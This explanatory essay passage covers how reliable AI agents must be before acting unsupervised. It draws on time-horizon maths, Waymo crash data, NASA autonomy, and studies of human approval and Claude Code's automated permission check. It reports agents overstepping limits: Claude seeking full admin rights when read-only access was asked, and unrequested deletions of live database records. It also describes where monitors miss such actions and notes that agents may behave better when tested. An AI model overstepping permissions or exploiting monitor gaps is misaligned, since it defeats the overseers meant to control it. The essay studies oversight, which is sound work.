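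Mathematics is a more important example. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). A failed attempt at a proof uses only computing time, so a model can make many attempts. OpenAI estimated that each result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro use (Chen, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*, 2026).

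Only some of the results came with formal proofs, which are written in a language such as Lean so that a program can verify every step. When a result has a formal proof, mathematicians do not have to trust the model or follow its argument. They only have to confirm that the statement in the code is the one they wanted to prove, which usually takes much less time.

The remaining results need human readers. Chen notes OpenAI's warning that results without formal proofs might contain errors, and Retraction Watch reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts for errors within a day. Three out of 722 is only 0.4%, but that counts only the errors found in the first day, so the true rate could be higher. Manuscripts are also easy to withdraw, unlike Knight's trades, which the company could not take back.

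Such a model can be free to try any argument, as long as trying it affects nothing else. The case for this freedom is weaker if the search involves actions such as running laboratory experiments or using other people's computers, because checking the final answer does not undo harm done during the search.

People can also use this arrangement for physical actions if they check the plan first. In December 2025 JPL had Claude plot the waypoints for two of Perseverance's drives, a job human planners normally do. Engineers ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover and verified over 500,000 variables before sending them to Mars. The rover drove 210 metres on the first drive and 246 metres on the second.

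### When people cannot check the answer either

Griffiths mentions that Go experts find some AI moves alien because they cannot see what the moves are for. The system may have chosen a move for a small advantage many turns later. An expert who would not have thought of the move may be unable to judge it on its merits and have to rely on how often the system wins.

Medical diagnosis can present the same difficulty with much higher stakes. In an invented example, researchers give a diagnostic system and a group of generalist doctors the same very hard cases, and the system is right 80% of the time and the doctors 40%.

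In a test like this, the researchers can mark the answers because each case already has an established diagnosis, which a doctor seeing a new patient doesn't have. If the doctor overrules the system whenever the two disagree, the patient always gets the doctor's own diagnosis, which is right 40% of the time on such hard cases. Always accepting the system's diagnosis would raise this to 80%. The doctor can do better than that only by recognising which of the system's answers are wrong, and accuracy scores for doctors and machines working separately do not measure how often that would happen.

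The main basis for trust is therefore the system's record on cases where the answer is known. That record is only useful to the extent that the test cases resemble the work the machine will do. Real patients can be vague or forget symptoms, which a written case may not capture. It also matters which doctors the system is compared with, because generalists would normally refer very hard cases to specialists. Results like those in the example would be good evidence that the system diagnoses such cases better than a generalist working alone, but weaker evidence that the task is beyond a hospital full of specialists.

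Doctors can also check some diagnoses before starting treatment. If the system suspects an infection, a laboratory test may confirm it, much as a computer can check a proof written in Lean. A hospital could let the system propose any diagnosis and any cheap, safe test, but require confirmation before surgery. For conditions that no test can confirm in time, the hospital still has to decide how good the system's track record must be before relying on its diagnosis.

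## How reliable must a machine be before it is given more freedom?

The reliability a machine needs depends on what its mistakes cost. Suppose that a person can check each action at a cost *a*, that the check catches every mistake, and that an uncaught mistake costs *C*. If the machine fails at a rate *r*, skipping the check saves *a* and loses *rC* on average. The machine should therefore act without approval only if

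r < a / C.

If a check costs $2 and a mistaken refund costs $20, a machine that fails up to 10% of the time can issue refunds alone. If a mistaken payment costs $100,000, the failure rate has to be below 1 in 50,000. Real checks miss some mistakes, so they are worth less and the acceptable failure rate is somewhat higher.

*r* is hard to find. It rises with the length of the job, and a short record of good performance provides little evidence of its value.

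### How small errors add up

Suppose a job has n steps, the machine gets each step right independently with probability p, and one wrong step ruins the job. The machine then completes the job with probability p^n. For 100 steps, this is about 37% at p = 0.99 and 90% at p = 0.999. To complete 99% of such jobs, the machine needs p = 0.9999. Someone who watches a few steps at p = 0.99 will probably see no mistakes, even though the machine fails most 100-step jobs.

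The formula underestimates how often a machine succeeds if the machine can recover from errors. If it notices and repairs a share c of them, the chance of a lasting error at each step falls from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − c). With p = 0.99 and c = 0.9, that chance falls from 0.01 to 0.001, so the machine completes about 90% of 100-step jobs instead of 37%. This applies only to errors that can still be undone. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) compared failed attempts by older and newer AI agents and found that the newer ones adapted much better to mistakes, while the older ones tended to repeat actions that had failed.

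The formula also underestimates how many jobs a machine completes when its errors cluster. If a machine misreads the instructions for 1% of its 100-step jobs and gets every step of those jobs wrong, it gets 99% of steps right overall and completes 99% of the jobs, rather than the 37% the formula predicts.

### The half-life model

Nobody knows in advance how many steps it takes to fix a software bug. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, instead measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person needs for it. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of this human time. Its probability of completing a task of length t is then

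S(t) = 2^(−t/h),

where h is its 50% time horizon. The horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive substance, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

To find the longest task that the agent completes with probability q, set S(t) = q and solve for t:

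t = h × ln(q) / ln(0.5).

This makes the 80% horizon 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon 0.0145 times the 50% horizon. So an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours has an 80% horizon of 3.2 hours and a 99% horizon of about 9 minutes. Each further nine in the success rate, as in 99.9% or 99.99%, divides the horizon by about ten.

Ord found that this curve fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own, although it has one adjustable parameter instead of two. Controlled tests also give it some support. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) analysed 10,664 attempts at tasks of varying length and found that success fell by a constant factor per step in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, success followed a threshold or a cliff, with strong models staying nearly perfect up to a critical length and then failing. A cliff makes it harder to extend a machine's freedom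 gradually, because a perfect record on slightly shorter tasks gives no warning of the failure.

METR's measurements of the 80% horizon fit the half-life model less well. The model predicts an 80% horizon about a third as long as the 50% horizon, but *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* put it at between a quarter and a sixth. For Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, METR (2026) estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of just over one hour, rather than the nearly four hours the half-life model predicts.

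Later analyses added a second parameter, k, which lets the failure rate change during a task:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k).

This is Ord's model when k = 1. If k is below 1, the agent becomes less likely to fail in the next minute the further it gets. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites Hamilton's estimates of k, which are 0.6 to 0.9 for leading AI models and about 0.37 for people. It also quotes Ord's 2026 conclusion that agents probably do not have a constant failure rate after all.

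The choice of curve has a modest effect on the 80% horizon and a very large effect on the 99% horizon. The table shows the horizons of an agent whose 50% horizon is 10 hours. The slope in the last row roughly matches METR's results for Opus 4.6.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate (k = 1) | 3.2 hours | 8.7 minutes |
| Falling failure rate, k = 0.9 | 2.8 hours | 5.4 minutes |
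| Falling failure rate, k = 0.6 | 1.5 hours | 31 seconds |
| METR's logistic curve, slope 0.6 | 1.0 hour | 17 seconds |

None of the 99% figures is a measurement. METR does not report a 99% horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

### Why agents fail on long tasks

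A value of k below 1 might mean that agents settle into a task and make fewer mistakes as they go. Zhao proves that success curves cannot establish this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 100 hours on half of its tasks and 1 hour on the other half, with a constant failure rate on each. It completes 75% of one-hour tasks. Squaring that rate predicts 56% for two-hour tasks, but the agent completes 62%, because nearly all its failures are on the hard half.

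A machine's reliability can vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, a 2025 model, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, meaning that it was estimated to succeed half the time on tasks that take a person that long. METR reports that, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Splitting long tasks into shorter ones would not help much with the tasks it always fails. A company would gain more by finding out which kinds of task the agent can do and letting it do those unsupervised.

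Zhao also tested the assumption that a step is equally hard in a short task and a long one. Zhao gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, a chain of simple sums in which each answer fed into the next. The model got every step of a 24-step chain right in 697 of 800 attempts, but in only 573 when the same steps were the first half of a 48-step chain. Most of the drop seems to have come from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. The success rate of a second model, gpt-oss-20b, fell by 31 percentage points when its chain grew from 48 steps to 96.

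Leading models might handle such sums easily, so the size of the effect may not carry over to them. But the effect is direct evidence against treating a long task as a series of short ones, so an agent's record on short tasks can overstate how well it will do the same work inside a longer one.

### The newest time horizons

METR updated its measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If a working week here means a 50% success rate on 40-hour tasks, the half-life model implies an 80% success rate on tasks of about 13 hours and a 99% success rate on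 tasks of 35 minutes. If the success rate instead follows a curve shaped like the one for Opus 4.6, those lengths fall to about 4 hours and just over one minute.

Horizons this long are uncertain. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and in May METR warned that its tasks at the time could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The 80% horizon also depends heavily on a few odd failures. When METR recalculated the horizons of Opus 4.6 as if it had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, the 80% horizon almost doubled, while the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 50% horizon fell because the curve has only two parameters, so a change at one end moves the other.

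The time a task takes a person is also an imperfect measure of its difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute time horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Real work seems to be harder than METR's tests. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete without help 46% of the company's research tasks that last two to four hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares OpenAI's internal data with an estimate of how leading models would score on METR's tasks. The task length at which models succeed 80% of the time is an estimated 26.7 hours on METR's tasks, 133 times the roughly 12 minutes in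 OpenAI's data.

The 26.7 hours is Naam's extrapolation from a different index of AI capability, so the ratio is rough. The 12 minutes may also understate what the agents can do. If a fifth of the internal tasks were impossible for reasons unrelated to the agent, such as missing data, even a perfect agent would barely reach an 80% success rate on tasks of any length. Still, even noisy figures from a manager's own organisation are more useful than a benchmark for deciding whether to let an agent work unsupervised.

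### What a clean record proves

A machine that has never failed may still have a substantial failure rate. If it fails with probability r on each trial and the trials are independent, the probability of n successes in a row is (1 − r)^n. To find the largest r that is reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − r)^n = 0.05, so r ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n.

If a machine completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 3/n. If the true rate were higher, a clean record of that length would occur less than 5% of the time. The true rate may well be much lower, but the record is not enough to establish that.

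Perseverance's method for locating itself on Mars was right at all 264 stops in JPL's test, so the upper bound on its failure rate is 3/264 (about 1.1%), or about one failure in 90 uses.

The bound assumes the trials are independent, and repeated attempts at the same task usually are not. Suppose a company tests an agent on 30 tasks, ten times each, with no failures. Counting 300 trials gives an upper bound of 1%. But if the agent always succeeds on some tasks and always fails on others, as GPT-5 often did, the repeats add almost no information. The company has in effect sampled only 30 tasks, so the upper bound on the share of tasks the agent cannot do is 10%.

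### Self-driving cars

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the RAND Corporation, asked how far self-driving cars would have to drive to prove that they are safe. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars kill no more people than this, they would have to drive

3 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. One death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Injuries are much more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough to match human drivers on that measure.

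Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not show whether driverless cars were safe before they went on sale. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has since collected much of its evidence while carrying passengers. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Waymo employees Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared the company's crash rates with those of human drivers.

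The researchers counted every crash of a Waymo car with nobody in the driver's seat that the company had reported to the US road safety regulator, whoever was at fault. For the human rate, they used police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same areas, leaving out motorways. They then weighted the human figures towards the places where Waymo drives most and corrected them for minor injuries that people do not report to the police.

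Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury or death (95% confidence interval: 39% to 99%). The interval is wide because such crashes are rare. By September 2025 the cars had driven a total of 127 million miles, and Waymo reported a 91% reduction.

This is strong evidence that the cars injure fewer people than the average driver in those cities. That average includes drunk drivers and old cars with poor brakes, so the advantage over a sober person in a new car must be smaller. The same data are much weaker evidence about deaths. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about 1.4 deaths in 127 million miles, and an equally dangerous fleet would have about a one-in-four chance of causing none over that distance. A large fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely, because the same kinds of crash cause both, but it does not measure the change in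 deaths.

### Why a record may not carry over

Waymo's figures come from its own routes, so they give little direct evidence about snow if few of the miles were driven in it. An AI agent's record on one task may not even predict how well it does another task in the same office. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents passed 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks. Agents also do worse when their answers can't be marked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of them useful. An agent that can tell a test from real work could also behave better in the test.

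A new version can invalidate the record of the old one. Knight Capital moved its counter in 2005 and traded for seven years before a software update exposed the fault. Strictly speaking, every update resets n to zero. That reset is too severe for a small correction to one component, but about right when a company replaces the whole model behind its agent. It is a particular problem for AI agents because, at the current pace, a new model comes out long before the old one has a long record.

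NASA faced both difficulties with autonomous software for running spacecraft. *Trusted Autonomy for Spaceflight Systems*, by Freed, Bonasso and colleagues, explains why mission managers usually refused to fly it. A conventional spacecraft follows a list of timed commands, such as turning a thruster on at a set time and off two seconds later. If conditions differ from what engineers expected, the spacecraft shuts down most activities and waits for instructions. Autonomous software instead takes a goal, such as keeping a camera pointed at a target, and works out the commands itself.

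Managers had good reasons for caution. They found the software's decisions hard to understand and inspect, and it was usually a research prototype or custom-built, so the mission would be its first real use. They also could not test it the way aircraft makers test airliners. New airliners make many test flights, and if flaws appear later, a pilot can take over or land. Space missions are rare and offer neither option. Because the software adapted to its surroundings, tests in one environment did not show how it would act in another.

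The few exceptions were limited. NASA intended Remote Agent, a program on the Deep Space One probe, to control the spacecraft for the whole mission, but managers cut this to two weeks of partial control during a period when nothing critical was happening. They allowed another program onto the Earth Observing-1 satellite only after the satellite had finished its main mission.

Remote Agent justified some of the caution. Before the flight, researchers used model checking, which explores every state a model of the software can reach, and found several timing errors that ordinary tests had missed. During the flight, an error of the same type froze the program, in a part they had not checked. Model checking avoids the 3/n bound because it does not rely on a sample of trials, but its results are only as reliable as the model and cover only the parts that someone has modelled.

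Freed and colleagues think that the most effective source of trust in complex software may be long use by many different people in many different applications. This creates a circular problem for managers, since software that nobody flies cannot build up a record. As a partial solution, they suggest separating the general reasoning program from the description of a particular spacecraft. Missions can then share the program and its record, and engineers need only check the new description.

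### Graduated autonomy

Graduated autonomy means starting a machine under close supervision and relaxing the approval requirements as evidence of its reliability builds up. NASA's two experiments were an early form of this, because managers gathered evidence at times when a failure would do little harm. An office could do the same with an AI agent. At first, a person approves every action. Later, the agent handles small, reversible actions alone while people check a sample of them. If its record stays good, it can then take larger actions.

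The two formulas above show how much evidence each stage needs. The machine can act alone if r < a/C, and a clean record shows that r is below about 3/n, so the number of clean trials has to be at least

n = 3C / a.

Suppose again that a check costs $2, and that the agent handles 50 cases a day.

| Cost of one mistake | Highest acceptable failure rate | Clean trials needed | Time at 50 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
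| $20 | 10% | 30 | Less than a day |
| $200 | 1% | 300 | 6 days |
| $2,000 | 0.1% | 3,000 | 2 months |
| $100,000 | 0.002% | 150,000 | 8 years |

Graduated autonomy works well in the first two rows, because a company can collect the evidence within about a week and quickly collect it again when it changes the model. It is feasible in the third row if the model stays the same for several months. In the last row, the company would almost certainly have replaced the agent several times before finishing the count. Users who relax their checks after a few good weeks have far less evidence than this.

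The trials also have to resemble the task the machine will be given. An agent that has issued 200,000 small refunds without a mistake has not shown that it can handle a $100,000 payment, even though the table requires only 150,000 clean trials. Someone attempting fraud will put more effort into the large payment.

Supervision can make an agent look more reliable than it is. If a person corrects the agent's mistakes before they take effect, the company sees no failures. It should therefore count the proposals that people rejected or changed, including proposals to act outside the agent's permissions. If the person approves everything without looking, the record shows only that nobody noticed a problem.

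A single failure does not have to send the agent back to the start. With one failure in n trials, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from about 3/n to about 4.7/n. For 300 trials that is 1.6% instead of 1%, which calls for more checking of $200 decisions but not of $20 ones. A new version is a better reason to go back a stage. Replaying old cases, as JPL did with the rover's 264 stops, can shorten the delay, but only if those cases contain all the information the new version would need.

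When even one failure would do too much harm, the designer can reduce the possible harm rather than wait for a long enough record, which is impractical. If the company blocks all payments above $200, a mistake costs at most $200, and the agent needs 300 clean trials rather than 150,000. The company also has to cap the total, because an agent that repeats a $200 mistake 500 times still loses $100,000.

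## Can human supervision make up for an unreliable machine?

The rule that a machine should act alone only if r < a/C treats the person's check as perfect. In some tests, though, supervisors miss most errors. How many they catch depends on how much they trust the machine, how much practice they have at the task, and how many requests they have already answered that day.

### Calibrated trust

In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour. One can change without the other. A pilot may trust the autopilot but have no time to switch it on.

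Trusting a machine too much or too little can do harm. When the automated navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators, by contrast, trusted automated controllers too little, so they rejected them and lost the benefits.

A person's trust in a machine can match its average reliability and still be wrong for every task. Lee and See therefore add two requirements to calibration. *Resolution* is how much a person's trust changes when the machine's capability changes, and *specificity* is whether that trust applies to a particular function at a particular time. If an AI agent wrote excellent tests but made poor database changes, and an office's staff trusted it moderately at everything, they would check the tests too much and the database changes too little.

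A general warning not to trust machines may not help. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of a machine's failures when its reliability stayed constant, compared with 18.7% for the others. Lee and See suggest, as an idea for further research, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the situation.

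Parasuraman and Riley (1997) call over-reliance on automation *misuse* and neglect of it *disuse*. They traced disuse largely to false alarms, which become more common when designers overlook how rare the danger is. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and an alarm catches every dangerous action but also goes off for 1% of safe ones. In 100,000 actions it gives 100 real warnings and 999 false ones, so 91% of its warnings are false. A system that asks for approval of every action is an even worse alarm, because 99.9% of its requests concern safe actions.

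### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating a job can make the human part of it harder. The paper is about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits.

1. Designers automate the parts of the job that they know how to automate. The operator gets whatever is left, including situations that nobody could specify in advance.
2. The operator also has to watch the automatic system and take over if it fails.
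3. Skills fade without use. An experienced operator can bring a process smoothly to a new level with very few actions, whereas an inexperienced one makes it swing around the target. Someone who has only been watching may have become inexperienced again.
4. Operators usually have to take over because something has gone wrong, which is when they need more skill than usual.

An operator who takes over also needs to know the current state of the process. Bainbridge notes that operators of manual plants sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who responds to an alarm has to make decisions without that preparation.

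Watching is no easier, since attention to rare events fades within about half an hour. Alarms help, but then someone has to notice when an alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log does not ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. More fundamentally, if a company installed a computer because human judgement was not good enough, the operator has no sound basis for deciding which of the computer's decisions to overrule.

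Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that isn't possible, training them on simulators. By this argument, operators of the most successful systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice.

Bainbridge gives reasons and examples but does not measure how quickly people lose their skills. The argument is strongest when nobody can stop the process, as with an aircraft in flight. Users can usually pause an agent that writes software while they work out what it has done, but they still have to understand work they did not do. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use such agents. Agents had reduced the workload of 83%, yet 59% found it very or extremely demanding to understand and review code they had not written. Bainbridge also suspected that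 the first people to monitor automated plants were relying on skills from their years of manual work, which later generations would not have. The same may be true of developers who learned to program before they had agents.

### How people supervise a coding agent

Claude Code is Anthropic's agent for writing software. In early 2026 it asked the user before each action by default, but users could switch to automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses data from millions of interactions to examine how users supervised it.

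Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching and stepping in, or from being in the loop to being on the loop.

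That is plausible, but the rise in interruptions is weak evidence that users are more vigilant. Users who approve each action can refuse a bad one instead of interrupting, so interruptions would rise when approval requests disappear even if users were no more attentive. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much.

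Claude Code also limited its own autonomy. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. In 35% of its stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval before acting. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code may not have stopped at the right moments.

Anthropic also argues that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was smooth across model releases, so better models were probably not the only cause. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

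Anthropic also cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% time horizon of nearly five hours, but warns against comparing this directly with the length of a turn. An agent that fails half of its tasks also can't usefully handle them without supervision. The staff data are better evidence for an overhang, but they come from people who know the product unusually well. To show that users are too cautious, Anthropic would also need to know how much harm the additional errors would do.

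### How many dangerous actions people catch

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a more direct test. A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which had no effect if approved.

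Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the command. An automated check, given the same commands, blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that 800 commands were blocked only by the check and 6 only by the tester. The rest of the table can be calculated from these figures.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
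| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, so the testers would have added very little to the check. They caught only 5% of the commands that it missed, which is worse than their overall rate. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, explains why this happens. The probability that two checks both miss an error is

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses) + covariance,

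and the covariance tends to be positive because some errors are hard for everyone to spot. Here the product is 9.5% and the actual figure is 10.4%.

The testers also got worse during a session, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the check's rate stayed the same. Part of this drop may be because people who click quickly answer more requests, so they account for more of the later results.

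If reviewers tire, asking them about more actions can make a system less safe. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who is perfect for the first 50 reviews and then becomes steadily less reliable. Sending this reviewer 72% of the actions let through 22% of the dangerous ones, while sending all of them let through 39%. Turan notes that the result depends on the assumed pattern of fatigue. Anthropic's testers provide some evidence that detection declines, but their detection rate started at 17%, not the 100% assumed in the simulation.

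Anthropic's testers were not protecting their own projects, and someone whose customer database is at stake would probably read more carefully. People did much better in another experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Those who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the seven.

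Yan's participants had an easier job. They reviewed only 18 requests, each explaining an action in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were out of bounds. But the cases were less clear-cut. One was the purchase of $12 travel insurance, which some participants may have wanted. For another group, a model approved eight routine actions itself and referred the other ten, including all seven that were out of bounds. The participants still approved 46% of those seven. Removing routine requests did not help here, perhaps because 18 requests are too few to tire anyone.

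### Why people reject plans more often than commands

Claude Code's users reject only 3% of requests to approve a single action, but they reject 39% of the plans it proposes before starting work. The 3% figure does not by itself show that users are careless, because if one action in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. Users probably reject many plans because they disagree with the approach rather than because they see a safety problem.

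Requests for single actions also give people less information. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most of these requests show only a one-line command, while plans and previews of file changes provide the most information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a command to run a file called setup.py. The command looks routine, but anyone who approves it authorises whatever code the file contains.

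Developers who review an agent's code carefully may still approve its actions without a close look. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code often did this for at least one type of action, compared with 67% of the others. Knowing about the risks did not seem to help either. Of the developers who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who weren't. These are self-reports, and heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more actions, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for agent use. Developers who looked at line-by-line comparisons of the old and new code approved several types of risky action less casually, which suggests that it helps to have something concrete to examine.

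Some people stop reviewing altogether. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks switched off, and that 62% of users had at some point either switched the checks off or told the agent not to ask again about commands. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference, since the user may only be tired of being asked.

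### How the automated check works

The check replaces most approval requests with a decision by a second AI model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the steps:

1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead. So do edits inside the project folder, because the user can review and undo them later, and actions covered by narrow rules that the user has set.
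2. A fast filter looks at everything else and answers yes or no. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
3. If the filter objects, the model considers the action again and reasons about it before deciding.
4. If the model still objects, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to decide.

The model that checks the agent's actions sees those actions and the user's messages, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot talk it into approving something. It has to judge whether the user authorised an action, not just whether the action would serve the user's goal. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked for read-only access to billing data and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control, but the check blocked it.

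In tests of an early version, the filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. The second look reduced this to 0.4%, but the complete check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

False alarms matter less here than they would for a person. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, these rates imply that about five out of six blocks are mistakes. But after a mistaken block, the agent usually just has to try once more, and the model does not start ignoring its own alarms.

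A more serious worry is that the agent and the check may have the same blind spots. Both are Claude models, and Ghanem argues that models from the same family, or with overlapping training data, are likely to make similar errors. The experiment with paid testers did not test this, because the researchers chose the dangerous commands. The 52 real actions are a better test, and the check did somewhat worse on them, but the sample is too small to show that shared blind spots were the reason.

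In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might have asked the agent to "clean up" some work without meaning to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic concedes that the check is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action.

By November 2026 the check was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

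### Results in everyday use

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using a model to grade the harm in each. Of the sessions where people approved the actions, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting records from a live database, compared with 2.4% of the sessions that used the automated check.

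Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may differ in other ways. People may keep manual approval for their riskiest work, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. If the most careful people prefer manual approval, it would look better than it is.

Looking only at flagged sessions can also make two equally safe modes appear different. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each mode had 100,000 sessions, 63 of which contained serious harm. If Anthropic's systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 automated ones, including all the harmful ones, the rates of serious harm among flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4%. The comparison therefore gives only modest support to the experiment.

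The evidence for a gain in output has a similar weakness. Business customers who adopted the check submitted about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. Fewer interruptions could plausibly explain the increase, but the most enthusiastic teams may have adopted the check first. A count of pull requests also doesn't measure their size or quality. To measure the effect properly, Anthropic would have to assign the mode at random.

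### When is a review worth its cost?

Reviewing an action is worthwhile if

d × q × L > c,

where q is the probability of a harmful error, L is the loss it would cause, d is the share of errors that the reviewer catches, and c is the cost of the review. When d = 1, this is the same rule as r < a/C. Suppose that an error would cost $10,000 and a review costs $0.50, which is 30 seconds of someone's time at $60 an hour.

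| Probability of error (q) | Share caught (d) | Expected saving | Saving after cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | $10.00 | $9.50 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 13.6% | $1.36 | $0.86 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | $0.50 | $0 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100% | $0.10 | −$0.40 |

Review still saves more than it costs when q is 1 in 1,000 and the reviewer matches the average detection rate of Anthropic's testers. But it does not make the machine safe, because it only reduces the expected loss per action from $10 to $8.64. At the detection rate after 50 requests, review barely covers its cost. If the error is rare enough, even a perfect reviewer costs more than the losses they prevent.

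An automated check that stops 89% of harmful errors would cut the expected loss from $10 to $1.10 per action. A reviewer who then catches 5% of the remaining errors, as the testers did, would save less than six cents per action. A reviewer who catches all of them would save $1.10, so human review after the check is worth the money only if it is careful.

The cost c is easy to underestimate. It includes the interruption and the time the agent spends waiting. Each routine request may also reduce the attention later requests get. When d falls from 17% to 5%, the value of reviewing one of these $10 risks falls from $1.70 to $0.50.

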